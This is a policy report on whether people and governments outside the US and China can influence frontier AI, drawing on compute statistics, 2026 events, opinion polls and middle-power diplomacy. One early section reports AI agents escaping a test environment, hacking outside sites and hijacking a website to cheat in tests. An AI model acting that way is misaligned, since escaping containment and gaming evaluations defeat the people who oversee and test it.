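# AI risk warnings outside the United States and China: do people feel powerless, and are they right?

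## Why people outside the United States and China may feel powerless

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At present these are large models that write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China, the two AI superpowers, develop nearly all of them. Some of the people who build frontier AI warn that it could cause enormous harm, up to the extinction of humanity. Almost four-fifths of the world's people live outside these two countries. Such a disaster would harm them too, but they can't vote in US elections and have no say in China's government.

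A person outside the United States and China who hears warnings about AI risk may well feel powerless. Whether they are powerless and whether the feeling keeps them out of politics are separate questions.

### How concentrated development is

According to *Capability club*, an early 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge AI models between them, while the rest of the world released 13. The 90% figure is consistent with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. (GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models.) Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing,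 now play a marginal role.

A newer estimate, from an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, compared with 10% in the older estimate. The difference does not show that the rest of the world is catching up, because the older estimate adds up the performance of computing clusters and the newer one tracks shipments of chips. China's share is also uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, but the range is very wide.

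Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count uses a list that Epoch AI selects by hand. It credits a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so a single model can count twice. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", because a model can qualify through high citations or historical significance. South Korea's five models may therefore not all rival the best American ones.

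A country's share of the world's AI chips can include chips owned by foreign companies. A data centre near Oslo adds to Norway's share even if Microsoft owns every chip in it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The United States and China are also far from equal. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the American makers of ChatGPT and Claude.

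*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), describes how the US government cut off other countries' access to advanced AI models in June 2026. Anthropic had announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its newest model, GPT-5.6. The government later lifted both restrictions.

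A cut-off like this is easy because of how companies release their models. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, and customers used 45 of them through an API, an internet connection to a model that stays on the company's own computers. The company can close that connection to a customer or a country at any time. It cannot do the same with an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, and unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release. The harm from a cut-off therefore depends on the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, losing access to Mythos does a country fairly little harm.

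### The warnings of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Reuters then revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a volunteer-edited German site and used it to cheat in tests, according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people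 intend, publicly agreed. He put the chance above 10% "within the next decade", according to NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026). Both men were talking about future systems. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

Within days Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, but President Trump did not. On 13 September Trump said that he worried about losing America's lead over China and that winning the competition would itself help with the risks (ABC13 Houston, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he called the fears a "hoax" (Mint, *AI development pace debate grows*). At the end of the month OpenAI delayed its latest model because its own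 researchers had safety concerns. A day after OpenAI announced the delay, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). His position was similar on 19 November, when he told the leaders of Pacific-rim economies in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

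### Why someone in Nairobi, Oslo or Seoul might conclude that nothing they do matters

Suppose a person in Nairobi wants frontier AI development to slow down. She would have to persuade the Kenyan government to care. Kenya would then have to persuade or press the United States or China, and one of those governments would have to restrain its companies. Any of these steps can fail, and she can vote only in Kenya's elections.

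Americans who dislike Trump's policy can vote against his party, but Norwegians cannot. Norwegians also have little direct influence over the AI companies, because the companies' headquarters, most of their staff and the courts with the most power over them are abroad. It is hard even to check the companies' claims from outside. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, which makes it harder for independent researchers to audit a model or test claims about its safety.

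Decisions in Washington can also affect countries that did not ask for them. Business Standard reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department brought data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil under a licensing rule for advanced American chips. The move is meant to keep Chinese companies from using those chips remotely, though none of the five countries is a party to the US-China rivalry behind the rule.

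The rivalry between the United States and China may be the most discouraging part, because competition with the other gives each country a reason to continue developing AI. In the United States, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs should answer for their creations but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports both remarks, citing Reuters.

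Chinese officials and state media treat the call to slow down as a way to keep China behind. The officials have not said that they must race because America is racing. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes a China Daily editorial that calls the three executives' appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Amodei's essay had given that reading some support, since it also asked for tighter curbs on Chinese model makers. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong in December that "development is paramount".

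Some officials in both the United States and China think AI could be harmful. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) notes that China's minister of state security named six principal risks in a September essay. A new Chinese safety framework also warns of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves and may escape human control. The two governments have agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. But from South Korea, this is a conversation between two other countries. If the United States will slow down only when China does, and China suspects a trap, it is hard to see how a South Korean voter could influence the outcome.

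Several commentators have concluded that countries outside the United States and China have little power over AI. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) describes smaller nations as "already dangerously dependent". According to the introduction to Vashistha's *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), the rest of the world has "little say" in how AI is built, tested and governed. Tewari argues in *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era*, a column in an Indian newspaper, that such countries depend on an order "that they critique but cannot mould". These are the opinions of professional commentators on world affairs, so they are poor evidence of how ordinary people in these countries feel.

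### Five beliefs about influence

"Powerless" can mean several things, and a person may feel one of them without the others. Achieng, an invented example, teaches at a secondary school in Nairobi.

| Belief | What it is | Does Achieng hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal efficacy | A person's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it | Yes. She follows the news about AI and knows how to write to her member of parliament. |
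| External efficacy | A person's belief that their government responds to people like them | No. She expects nobody to read the letter. |
| Collective efficacy | The belief that a group acting together can achieve its aim | Yes. She has seen her union win a dispute that no teacher could have won alone. |
| Belief in national influence | The belief that one's own country can affect how frontier AI is developed or governed | No. She thinks that American companies would ignore Kenya. |
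| Fatalism | The belief that nobody, in any country, can change the outcome | No. She thinks that Washington and Beijing could slow development down if they agreed to. |

If an interviewer asked Achieng whether she felt powerless over AI, she would probably say yes. A man in Oslo might also say yes, because he is sure that Norway can do nothing about AI, even though he is just as sure that his government listens to him. Their complaints are different, so more responsive politicians would help Achieng but not him.

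The most important distinction here is between doubting one's own country and fatalism. Achieng has given up on Kenya's government, but she thinks somebody could change course, so she has a reason to support an international campaign aimed at the US Congress or the AI companies. A fatalist, who thinks nobody could change course, has no such reason. Fear is also different from fatalism. Coxon's warning was extremely frightening, and he doubted that the industry was on track to stop a global race, yet he proposed a temporary ban on making models more capable.

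In June 2026, the US government told one company to withdraw its best models from foreign users and stopped another from releasing a new one, and both obeyed. To people abroad this is evidence of dependence, but it also shows that at least one government can restrain frontier developers when it wants to. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes private labs that increasingly rival states in power and reach. Americans would have as much cause for despair as Kenyans if that were the whole story, but the events of June count against it.

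### Middle powers

Much of the argument about influence concerns middle powers, which are states that cannot match the two AI superpowers but have enough wealth, technology or diplomatic standing to affect others. Authors disagree about which states qualify. ECFR names Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, and adds the European Union. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* names India, France, the UK and Japan, among others. Neither list names Kenya or Taiwan, although the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

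One problem with the term "middle power" is that it comes from diplomacy, where it ranks states by their overall influence, and influence in AI follows a different order. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, yet each produced only one notable model in 2025, while South Korea produced five. Winter-Levy and his co-authors also distinguish middle powers that are deeply involved in the supply chains of frontier AI from those that mainly feel its effects, and what is true of one group may be false of the other.

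The term "middle power" can also prejudge whether a country is powerless, because it implies that the country has some influence. Writers who use it often go on to recommend that such countries pool their resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from another American think tank, argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep "meaningful technological agency". That may be true of Japan and Canada, but it offers less to Kenyans unless Kenya can join them. In September 2026, Kenya did join Norway and others in a joint appeal for international oversight of frontier AI, which neither the United States nor China signed.

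### Three questions

The facts so far explain why somebody might feel powerless. They leave three things open.

Only asking people can show how common this feeling is. The wording matters, because answers to a question about "control over AI" may reflect any of Achieng's beliefs, or several at once. Asking how worried people are is no substitute, because a person can worry a great deal and still think that their government will cope.

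Whether people are right to feel powerless may differ between South Korea, Norway and Kenya, and it depends on what they are trying to influence. Slowing frontier AI development in California is much harder than deciding which AI products may be sold at home or getting a model tested before it is released there, so a country could fail completely at one of these and do well at another.

People who feel powerless about AI risk may stay out of politics, though frightened or angry people sometimes become more active. Taking part in politics may also make people feel more effective, so cause and effect could run in either direction. If voters give up on the subject, their government has little reason to spend money or goodwill on it. A country with real leverage might then leave it unused, which would make the voters' belief that their country could do nothing look correct.

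## Surveys of the public: worry, trust and sense of control

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries whether AI worries them and whom they trust to regulate it, so there is good evidence on who is worried. The big international surveys provide very little evidence on who feels powerless, in the sense of thinking that neither they nor their governments can influence AI companies.

The clearest figures on people's sense of control come from the United States, where most people say they have little control over AI in their own lives. Worry about AI varies a lot elsewhere. Many people in middle-income countries are hopeful about AI or unsure what to think, and people who expect AI to go well have little reason to feel helpless about it.

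### How worried people are

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked people in 37 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 37% were mainly concerned and a median of 41% felt both equally. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

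The interviews outside the United States ran from 8 February to 13 May 2026, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and Jacob Coxon resigned in September. They therefore show what people thought before the warnings became front-page news.

Pew Research Center also compared high-income and middle-income countries, using the World Bank's classification. The table gives the median for each group. The high-income group includes the United States.

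| Share of adults who... | 18 high-income countries | 18 middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| are not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 40% | 31% |
| are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
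| have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| have heard nothing at all about AI | 9% | 28% |

People in rich countries are much more worried about jobs than people in middle-income countries, but the gap in general concern is only nine points. The share who are mainly excited is about the same in both groups, and on these figures more people in middle-income countries have no firm view.

Some countries do not fit the pattern. South Koreans are among the most likely to expect job losses and rising inequality, yet 61% are equally concerned and excited, and 21% are mainly excited. Brazil is a middle-income country, but about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*. The share is similar in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece.

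Gallup, another American polling organisation, published much more positive results in September 2026. Working with Microsoft, which sells AI products, it interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that on average 72% felt curious, happy or excited about AI, while 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries. In China and Vietnam, more than 90% thought AI would mostly make daily life better.

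Much of the difference between Gallup and Pew probably comes from the questions they asked. Gallup's two averages add up to 113%, so some people must have reported both good and bad feelings. Gallup also counted curiosity as a positive feeling, although people can be curious about something that frightens them. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, which made a worried person less likely to be counted as an optimist.

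Gallup also asked only adults who had heard of AI about its future effects, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). In Malawi that was 12% of adults, or about 120 people in a sample of 1,000. Their views may be quite unlike those other Malawians would hold if they knew more about AI. Lau and Nugroho (2026) acknowledge in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy and relevant in one country can confuse people in another.

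*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), Gallup's summary of the results, singles out Western countries for their high levels of worry. The seven Western countries Gallup surveyed were the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand, Malta and the Netherlands. Five of these are mainly English-speaking, and Diego-Rosell's "worried West" leaves out France, Germany, Italy and Spain, all of which Pew surveyed.

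People in some poor countries are pessimistic too. Crónica lists Afghanistan, Malawi, Bangladesh, Egypt and Palestine among the most pessimistic about AI's future effects. In Egypt and Palestine, as in the United States, negative feelings were more common than positive ones. The two news reports disagree about what the American figure of 36% measures. Cave writes that it is the share who saw AI as mostly helpful, while Crónica gives it as the share who answered negatively. Both could be right only if the two shares were equal, so one report has probably misread the result.

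Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Asked whether AI would make society better or worse, people in the United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazil is among the most hopeful countries in this survey, though it ranks among the most worried in another. The two results may be consistent, because Brazilians can expect AI to help society and still feel uneasy about it in their own lives.

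Worry has been growing in some places. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI rose by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland and seven in the Netherlands. The French polling company Ipsos (2026) found that in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both years, people had become less likely to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. Nervousness is higher than it was five years ago in every country Ipsos tracks, but almost all of the rise came in the year ChatGPT became widely available.

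Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September 2026, in the week after Coxon resigned. According to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, between 45% and 51% in each country said that AI was advanced enough and that work on more powerful systems should pause, while between 31% and 40% wanted the work to continue. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. These numbers are high, but all six countries are rich, and there is no matching poll from Kenya, India or Vietnam.

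### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew has twice asked people how far they trust the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. In spring 2025 it asked in 25 countries (Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*). Between February and May 2026 it asked 13,696 adults in 12 other countries, most of them middle-income (Pew Research Center (2026)). These are the median shares who expressed trust:

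| Regulator | 25 countries, 2025 | 12 other countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

No country appears in both the 2025 and 2026 columns, so the differences between them could come entirely from which countries were surveyed, rather than from a fall in trust in the EU or a rise in trust in China. Nine of the 25 countries in the 2025 survey belong to the EU, and none of the 12 in the 2026 survey does. The 2025 group also included Japan, where 7% trusted China, and the United States, where 13% did. The 2026 group includes Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Malaysia, where people trust China more than they trust the United States or the EU.

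The choice of countries may explain much of the difference, since in the 2025 survey more people in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia trusted China on AI than distrusted it. To identify a trend, Pew would have to survey the same countries twice, as it did when it measured the rise in concern in Sweden.

People's trust in a country to regulate AI also depends on how much they like that country. In Peru, 57% of those with a favourable view of China trust it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey in 2025, the equivalent figures for the United States were 57% and 12%. Few respondents are likely to have studied Chinese or American AI law, so their answers are probably based in large part on their general opinion of the country.

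Pew also asked whether people trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh do, compared with about four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Americans were split in 2025, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not.

Trust in one's own government is the closest measure in the international surveys to belief in national influence, but it is a poor substitute. In a few cases, trust is highest where governments have the least power over frontier developers. Eight in ten Pakistanis trust their government on AI, but Pakistan has no frontier AI company, and it is unlikely that so many think Islamabad could restrain OpenAI. They were more likely thinking about what their government allows at home, since the question concerned the use of AI. Americans trust their government much less, though it can give orders to OpenAI and Anthropic.

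People who trust a foreign government to regulate AI well may not mind having no say in what it does. In 2025, at least six in ten people in Kenya, Nigeria and India trusted the United States to regulate AI, and majorities of Kenyans and Nigerians also trusted the EU. In most of the European countries surveyed, people broadly distrusted the United States on AI, and in all of the European countries except Hungary and Italy, a majority had little or no trust in China. A German who worries about AI and trusts neither of the governments that could restrain its developers has better grounds for feeling powerless than a Kenyan who trusts both. But about seven in ten Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, so many of them may think the EU can deal with the problem.

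Public First asked people whose AI models they trust. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that respondents trusted models from their own country most, with Japan the most trusted foreign source and the United States just behind. Most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. More than three-quarters of all respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. These people want national control but depend on foreign products for now. Public First's figures do not show whether they think their country could ever get that control.

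### Support for regulation

Majorities in most countries want governments to regulate AI. In Melbourne Business School's 2025 global study, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 70% of respondents said regulation was necessary. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, in which support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a King's College London survey in which two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

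This is some evidence against the idea that most people are fatalists, since a fatalist would have little reason to want an independent regulator. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and people can want a law without expecting anyone to pass it or American companies to obey it.

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,911 British adults, together with five focus groups. Asked to choose, 85% preferred stronger laws and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. But 80% did not trust the UK government's ability to control AI, and almost half trusted it "not at all". Stone notes that general distrust of government is lower, at 59% according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

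Of the results from outside the United States, the 80% figure comes closest to measuring powerlessness, but people could have had at least three reasons for their answer. Some may think that ministers do not listen to the public (low external efficacy), others that Britain is too small to control American companies (doubt about national influence), and others that nobody can control AI. Stone favours a version of the first explanation, in which people believe that the government can act but think that the industry has captured it. Several people in his focus groups said this, including an NHS clinician who complained that Labour's policy was "written by the tech industry that they're regulating". However, five focus groups cannot show how common each reason is among the 80%, and the survey question does not separate them.

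One participant, a policy researcher, rejected fatalism. She said that only government can make rules, so people have to demand that it become capable of making them. Stone also found that supporters of regulation were more likely to vote than opponents, which suggests that the public has not given up. Age could explain some of the difference, since concern about AI is highest among people over 55 and older people tend to vote more.

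### Questions about control

Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that a majority of Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. According to New Space Economy (2025), 57% felt this way in 2025, while only 13% felt they had a great deal or quite a bit of control. The share who wanted more control rose to 61%, from 55% a year earlier.

In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 Americans, 53% said they had little or no control over the use of AI in their medical treatment (Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*). White adults were more likely to say so (60%) than Black, Hispanic or Asian adults (40–43%). White Americans are not usually considered the least powerful group in American society, so people's sense of control over AI does not seem to depend simply on their social position.

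Both questions are about how AI affects the people it is used on, for example when a hospital uses it to read a scan. They don't cover influence over frontier AI. A retired man with no smartphone might feel that AI hardly affects his life and still have no influence over whether OpenAI trains a dangerous model.

Other surveys use "control" when describing the possibility that AI itself becomes uncontrollable. In August 2025, 67% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI would have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. "Our" could mean Americans, humanity or the respondent's own family. Many people in the 15 countries Public First surveyed also described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Someone who fears this might still be confident that governments could prevent the disaster if they acted in time.

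Academic surveys come somewhat closer to measuring people's sense of control. *Beyond Killer Robots (2026)*, a study of public opinion in nine countries, includes the statement that "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over decisions. The study combines it with three other statements, on unemployment, voter manipulation and threats to humanity's existence. American respondents averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 across all four, so the figure measures a general sense of risk.

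Another study, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), includes a statement similar to those in questionnaires on political powerlessness, "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The average answer was 5.07 out of 7, which leans towards agreement. But the study is about governments' own use of AI, and its 1,198 participants considered how officials or AI systems handle tax, welfare and bail. They may have been thinking of their own tax office, which voters can influence much more easily than an AI company in California.

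*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with questions on whether AI is a risk, whether its consequences are predictable, whether it requires regulation and whether the respondent's country should cooperate with others even if that means giving up some sovereignty. A respondent may find AI's consequences hard to predict because she thinks they depend on choices that governments have not yet made, so an answer of "unpredictable" should not be read as a belief that the future is fixed.

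The six-country Politico poll comes closest to measuring fatalism. On average, 12% agreed that AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity. These respondents presumably doubt that anyone will prevent this, but they may still think that someone could, as Coxon did. The share of fatalists could therefore be below 12%. It could also be higher, since a person can think the course of AI is unstoppable and expect it to end well.

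Pollsters could measure feelings of powerlessness properly without much difficulty. They could ask Canadians, for example, how much influence Canada has over the way American and Chinese companies develop AI, and whether any government could slow that development. National polls in Canada, Australia, South Korea, India or Brazil may already contain such questions. The published results of international surveys by Pew, Gallup and Public First cover worry, trust, use and expected effects, so they suggest where people might feel powerless but don't measure how many do.

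### Where people are likely to feel powerless

People can believe that their country has no influence over AI without being troubled by it. Many Vietnamese may well believe this, but more than nine in ten think AI will improve daily life, so they have little reason to be frustrated that their government cannot slow down OpenAI. Husan Chahal, an AI risk researcher whom Cave quotes, says many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. As a result, their policies may put less emphasis on catastrophic risks, and perhaps their citizens also hear less about them.

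Frustration is more likely where people are worried, know a fair amount about AI and live outside the two countries that develop it. In Pew's 2026 survey, general concern about AI was high in Canada, Australia, Italy, Greece and Poland, and many people there expected job losses and more inequality. Writers on middle powers also have these countries in mind. If people there feel powerless, they may be giving less encouragement to governments that have some influence over AI.

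People in middle-income countries worry about AI too. In the median middle-income country, 31% of adults are mainly concerned, and because these countries have far larger populations, they may contain more worried people in total than rich countries do. Their optimism could also fade. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam, told Cave that concern was rising in Singapore as news spread of AI agents going rogue, while people in Vietnam were still mostly excited.

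### Americans feel it too

Among Americans, 57% reported little or no control over AI in their lives, which suggests that people elsewhere don't feel powerless only because of the country they live in. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told pollsters from the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", and expected AI to keep developing whatever he did. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes him in its report on the AP-NORC October survey, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast.

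In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. So although Americans can vote against Trump's party, many do not see the other party as better on AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*), but Trump opposed one.

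British and American answers are sometimes almost identical. In Stone's survey, 65% of Britons thought that AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% in the American poll ten months later. Californians are an even better comparison, because most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California and the state can pass laws that bind them. TechEquity, an advocacy group that has worked with Stone, surveyed more than 1,400 Californians in 2025. Futurism reports that 55% were more concerned than excited about AI and that 59% expected it mostly to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. The British figures were 69% and 68%.

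Britons are somewhat gloomier than Californians. This could be because they live far from the AI companies, but it could equally be because of British politics, where the governing party had lost almost half its support in under two years. Majorities in both places think the rich will take most of the gains from AI. Some of how British people feel about AI may therefore have little to do with living outside the United States.

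## How governments see their own role, and which of them take part

Officials are better placed than voters to judge how much influence their country has over frontier AI, and they decide whether it takes part in international talks. In public, leaders of middle powers usually say their countries have influence if they act together. They rarely claim that their own country could slow American or Chinese developers by acting alone. An adviser who spoke anonymously in Ottawa in June 2026 thought Canada would achieve nothing by trying.

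Speeches and strategies are evidence that a government believes its country has influence, or at least wants to appear to believe it, but they cannot show whether the belief is correct.

### Canada after Davos

The best-known claim that middle powers matter comes from a speech by Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, described great powers using trade, finance and supply chains to coerce others. He conceded that great powers, unlike middle powers, can get by acting alone for now. He argued that a middle power that bargains alone with a much stronger state has to accept what it is offered, and ends up competing with similar countries to be the most accommodating. He concluded that middle powers are "not powerless" but have to work together, in different groups for different problems.

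Carney also argued that weaker states help to keep themselves weak. He borrowed an example from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, whose greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his shop window every morning. Nobody believes the slogan, but the system survives because every shopkeeper displays it. Carney said countries such as Canada had acted like the greengrocer when they praised international rules from which the strongest states exempted themselves. On this view, weaker states could become less weak if they stopped going along.

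Carney said very little about AI. He listed it among the areas where Canada was speeding up investment, and said Canada was cooperating with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". (Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run enormous data centres.) He was worried about dependence and did not mention dangerous AI or a slowdown, so the speech is weak evidence that he thought middle powers could make frontier AI safer.

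Canada's record on AI since then is mixed. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive think tank, notes that Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. But Canada still had no functioning AI law, because Bill C-27 had died after years of controversy. At the G7 summit in June, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an international coalition on AI, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. That doesn't necessarily contradict his Davos speech, since joining a coalition with many members is different from bargaining alone with Washington, but it falls well short of the independent "third path" he had recommended.

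After the warnings of September 2026, Carney suggested creating an AI counterpart to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. The board would evaluate AI models before their release, but it had not yet launched. In October, Solomon called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI in a speech at *Sovereignty is not solitude* (2026), an event held by the London think tank Chatham House.

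Trade offers the clearest sign that Carney meant what he said at Davos. GZERO Media, a world affairs news outlet, reports that the United States put a 50% tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods after trade talks collapsed in August, and that Canada matched it. Carney said that American demands to limit Canada's new trade alliances had helped cause the collapse. He accepted the tariffs to keep Canada free to form those alliances. But Canada's control over its own tariffs does not extend to the pace of work at OpenAI.

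### The meeting in Ottawa

In the week of the G7 summit, AI policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of AI risks that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio oversees. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat a remark but not name the speaker. One adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". BetaKit also reports that an adviser complained that the Davos speech had led to little meaningful action.

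The adviser who made the first remark said privately that Canada lacked "the right chips" for such a demand, apparently meaning bargaining chips, and should build a coalition of middle powers to get them. In a public speech, Carney had said much the same about middle powers in general, though less bluntly.

Another speaker, who had just visited California, said that staff at several frontier AI companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" and did not regard the US government as a reliable partner on AI safety. The claim is second-hand, and worried employees do not control their companies. But if it is true, middle powers have some allies inside the companies they hope to influence.

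### Britain and the UN speeches

Andy Burnham, Britain's new prime minister, sounded more confident. In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain had a "unique position as an honest broker" because it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU and works with China, India and Brazil. He promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to work towards a single set of global principles and standards for AI. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which governments agreed on principles and each applied them in its own way.

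Trump had repeated his opposition to regulation at the same assembly hours earlier (The Journal, *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety*, 2026). Burnham would have a chance to persuade the United States and China at the G20, since both are members, but either could refuse to agree. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both countries' support.

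Other leaders made similar appeals in more general terms. French President Emmanuel Macron spoke of reviving multilateralism, and the leaders of South Korea and Japan called for countries to work together. France also convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI risks, where leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face gave warnings. GZERO Media was unimpressed because middle powers had no agreed strategy.

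On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, argued that if the British state cannot control the technologies Britain depends on, British people cannot control them either. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes him as calling dependence on foreign technology "a question of democratic power". He would not accept a future in which Britain relied on technologies it "cannot understand or control", according to Free Press Journal's *British Indian AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Warns Of ‘Inevitable’ Cyber Breach* (2026). But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that his measures contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

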